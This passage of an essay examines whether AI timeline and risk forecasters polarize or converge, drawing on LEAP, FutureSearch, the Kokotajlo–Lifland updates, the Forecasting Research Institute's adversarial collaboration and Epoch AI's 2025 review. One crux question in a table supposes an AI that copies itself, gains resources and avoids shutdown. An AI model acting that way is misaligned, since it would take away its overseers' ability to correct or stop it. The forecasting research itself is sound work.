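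Many of these forecasters are also unsure of their own dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that, across LEAP's questions, only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty. So it would be misleading to describe them as two camps that each rule out what the other expects.

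The median expert in that report gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann proof came in 2026, and commentators interpreted it in opposite ways. If the institute repeated its question about AI's impact, it could see whether the panelists with the highest and lowest forecasts had moved further apart since the proof.

### Named forecasters who changed direction together

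The forecasting company FutureSearch tracks 15 forecasters, counting itself and the Metaculus community as one each. Its chart covers 2023 to April 2026 and shows when each expected AI to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) describes these changes:

| Period | Moved to earlier dates | Moved to later dates |
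|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Most forecasters | A few, including Tamay Besiroglu |
| During 2025 | Only Benjamin Todd | Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Dario Amodei, Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community |
| January to April 2026 | Everyone who updated | Nobody |

The forecasters mostly updated in parallel, and their shared direction reversed twice. Some exceptions may be cases of polarization. Besiroglu, for example, moved his timelines later while most others moved theirs earlier, so he would form a polarizing pair with anyone who already had shorter timelines than his and shortened them further. But such pairs are unusual in this chart.

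The author at FutureSearch admits to a feeling about which way the next update will go, but the history is a reason to be careful with such feelings. By early 2025, forecast dates had been getting earlier for two years. Someone who expected this to continue would have been wrong about most of the group for the rest of the year.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have given the most detailed account of how their forecasts changed. They co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI progress is very fast. Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Both moved their forecasts later during 2025. They had just become famous for a short timeline, so this is some evidence against the idea that people who defend a position in public can only become more extreme.

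In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland read the evidence a little differently, but both moved their forecasts back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid 2030. The gap shrank slightly, from a little over two years to about two. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that both had lowered their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one.

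They aren't independent of each other, though. In their summer update, which made their timelines slightly shorter again, Lifland and colleagues say that Kokotajlo partly defers to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, about how fast AI's help to programmers is growing. Colleagues who share a model and borrow each other's estimates will tend to move together whatever the evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland also both have short timelines by most people's standards, so their agreement is weak evidence of how they and a committed sceptic would react to the same result.

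### An attempt to bring two camps together

Between April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity couldn't recover. Although the participants were asked about risk rather than dates, and AI systems were far weaker then than they are today, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is an unusually careful record of what happens when two opposed camps study the same arguments.

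Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on existential risk from AI. Both sides then argued on an online forum and in paired video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's view. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

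Participants came to understand each other, but their forecasts changed little. The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between the medians therefore narrowed, which is the opposite of polarization. It shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3, because the sceptics' probabilities remained tiny.

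The average forecast, however, fell in both groups, from 0.54% to 0.46% among sceptics and from 28.4% to 23.8% among the concerned. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, a sixth did so only to correct a typing error, and four lowered theirs. Among the concerned, six lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

Even this modest convergence was partly due to outside events. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried gave this attention as their reason. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much the others would have moved without the debate.

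### The questions they expected to separate them

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants gave the chance of a "yes" and said how likely a catastrophe would be if it came. These are the medians for five of the questions:

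| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of it | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
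| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would become about ten times as worried if superforecasters became more worried, but most wouldn't change their view at all if alignment researchers became less worried. The groups still disagreed about whom to trust after weeks of polite argument.

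The sceptics thought a success on the mathematics question more likely than the concerned did, and neither group's median estimate of the risk would have changed much if it happened. So if the Riemann proof counts as a "yes", it should hardly affect either group's view, going by what they said in advance. Economic growth of 4% made no difference to the median person in either group, though people often argue as if it would.

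The question about dangerous abilities, in the first row, would reduce disagreement most. The researchers illustrate it with two participants called Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, who was at 22.9%. If the answer were "yes", Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would rise only slightly, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If it were "no", Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. Weighting the two outcomes by a blend of Blake's and Yael's own probabilities, the researchers estimate that learning the answer would remove about 5% of the pair's disagreement.

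Yael and Blake disagree about whether the evidence is likely to narrow the gap between them. Yael gives a "yes" a 31.5% chance. By the martingale property, she expects her own forecast to stay at 22.9% on average, and she expects Blake's to barely move. Blake gives a "yes" only a 15% chance, so he expects Yael's forecast to fall to about 21%, a little closer to his.

The question about alignment researchers was the most likely to push people apart. Riley, a participant with a forecast of 30%, would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic with a forecast of almost zero, wouldn't move either way. She gives the researchers only a 1% chance of becoming less worried, so she expects Riley to end up at nearly 34%, even further from her. Claire and Riley can foresee this because they assign different likelihoods, with only Riley treating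 the researchers' opinions as evidence about the risk.

Answers to a longer-term question show that people in the same camp can also read an event in opposite ways. The question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, which the median concerned participant gave a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Among the concerned, five would become more worried and six less. Some participants saw the growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was on the way.

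The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* says the researchers had hoped to find stronger cruxes. It suggests that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to reduce the disagreement much, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This isn't a strict rule, since two people might disagree about a risk only because they disagree about whether some earlier event will happen. But it fits the paper's finding that no single question resolving by 2030 explained more than about a tenth of the gap.

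Much of the two camps' disagreement about the danger of AI was about timing, and their forecasts for the distant future were much closer. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned gave a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The median forecast for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

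### Whether the camps had predicted different results

Two camps have little reason to move closer together or further apart if both expected what happened. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 offers a rare chance to check whether they did, because the people surveyed gave their timelines as well as their predictions for the year.

Respondents who expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but were about as accurate. They averaged −0.014 and the rest 0.059 on a scoring system where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2, a difference that could easily be chance. The median forecast across the whole survey was very close on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems. It was too high on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, at 88% against an actual 80.9%, and too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench, at 62% against 82%, and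 on OSWorld, which tests everyday computer use, at 60% against 72.6%.

If neither camp predicted the year's results better than the other, those results give neither much reason to move toward the other's view. A forecaster with short timelines and one with long timelines could both think 2025 went roughly as expected without distorting the evidence. However, we can't draw conclusions from the survey about people with very long timelines. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited participants mainly through X and its own newsletter, and 90% of them expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2040.

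The review also comes close to comparing forecasts before and after a model release. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast rose from about 30% below the eventual result before o3 to about 10% above it afterward. But the two medians may come from different people, and they don't show whether the two camps responded differently.

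Revenue came out at almost twice the median forecast, which Epoch AI's reviewer found the most striking result. Dwarkesh Patel had argued that AI becomes more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the benchmark scores largely support this claim but the revenue figures count against it. Revenue may be a better place to look for disagreement than benchmarks, since people can still argue about whether high sales mean that AI is useful.

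### Why the public argument can look more polarized

A record of published forecasts leaves out most of the people who argue about AI in public. FutureSearch points out that most famous people in the field don't make specific predictions, and those who do rarely update them. Someone who publishes a date, changes it and explains why is probably more willing than average to change their mind. If stubborn forecasters never publish an updated forecast, the records will make the field look less polarized than it is.

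An average forecast can also change because different people took part, so a change in the Metaculus community's forecast doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their minds. LEAP avoids this problem by matching people across surveys, but panelists who drop out may differ from those who stay.

Definitions vary too. LEAP's question about AGI requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. It asks when most panelists will agree that this has happened, which could be some time after it does. The AI Digest's survey used a definition that seems to include physical work. The FutureSearch author admits that it is a stretch to say some of the forecasts in its chart predict the same thing.

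Even a single forecaster's definition can change. Until the summer of 2026, Lifland and colleagues did not make clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. They now assume in their forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This change would give an earlier date to anyone who had been allowing for delays, even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

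Forecasters can also change their views without any news. In a comment on Kokotajlo and colleagues' update, one forecaster first claimed to have timelines between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more carefully, found this wasn't accurate and moved towards slightly longer timelines. The forecaster added that these views "aren't that stable on reflection". If careful forecasters can move this much by thinking again, a small change between two surveys is weak evidence that they responded to any particular news.

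Summaries can exaggerate what forecasters said. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of one question after readers noticed that the question had asked people to predict a judgement by others, not to give their own probability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that a blog summary of another LEAP survey made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in this, but readers who saw only the summary would have missed the qualifications.

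Public statements also cover a wider range than the forecasts do. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' statements about imminent superintelligence. This compares two groups at one time, so it doesn't show that public statements have been moving apart. Essays probably polarize more than probabilities do, because an author who answers a rival has to stress the points on which they differ. Testing this would require collecting probabilities from the essayists themselves, on the same fixed question, before and after the releases they write about.
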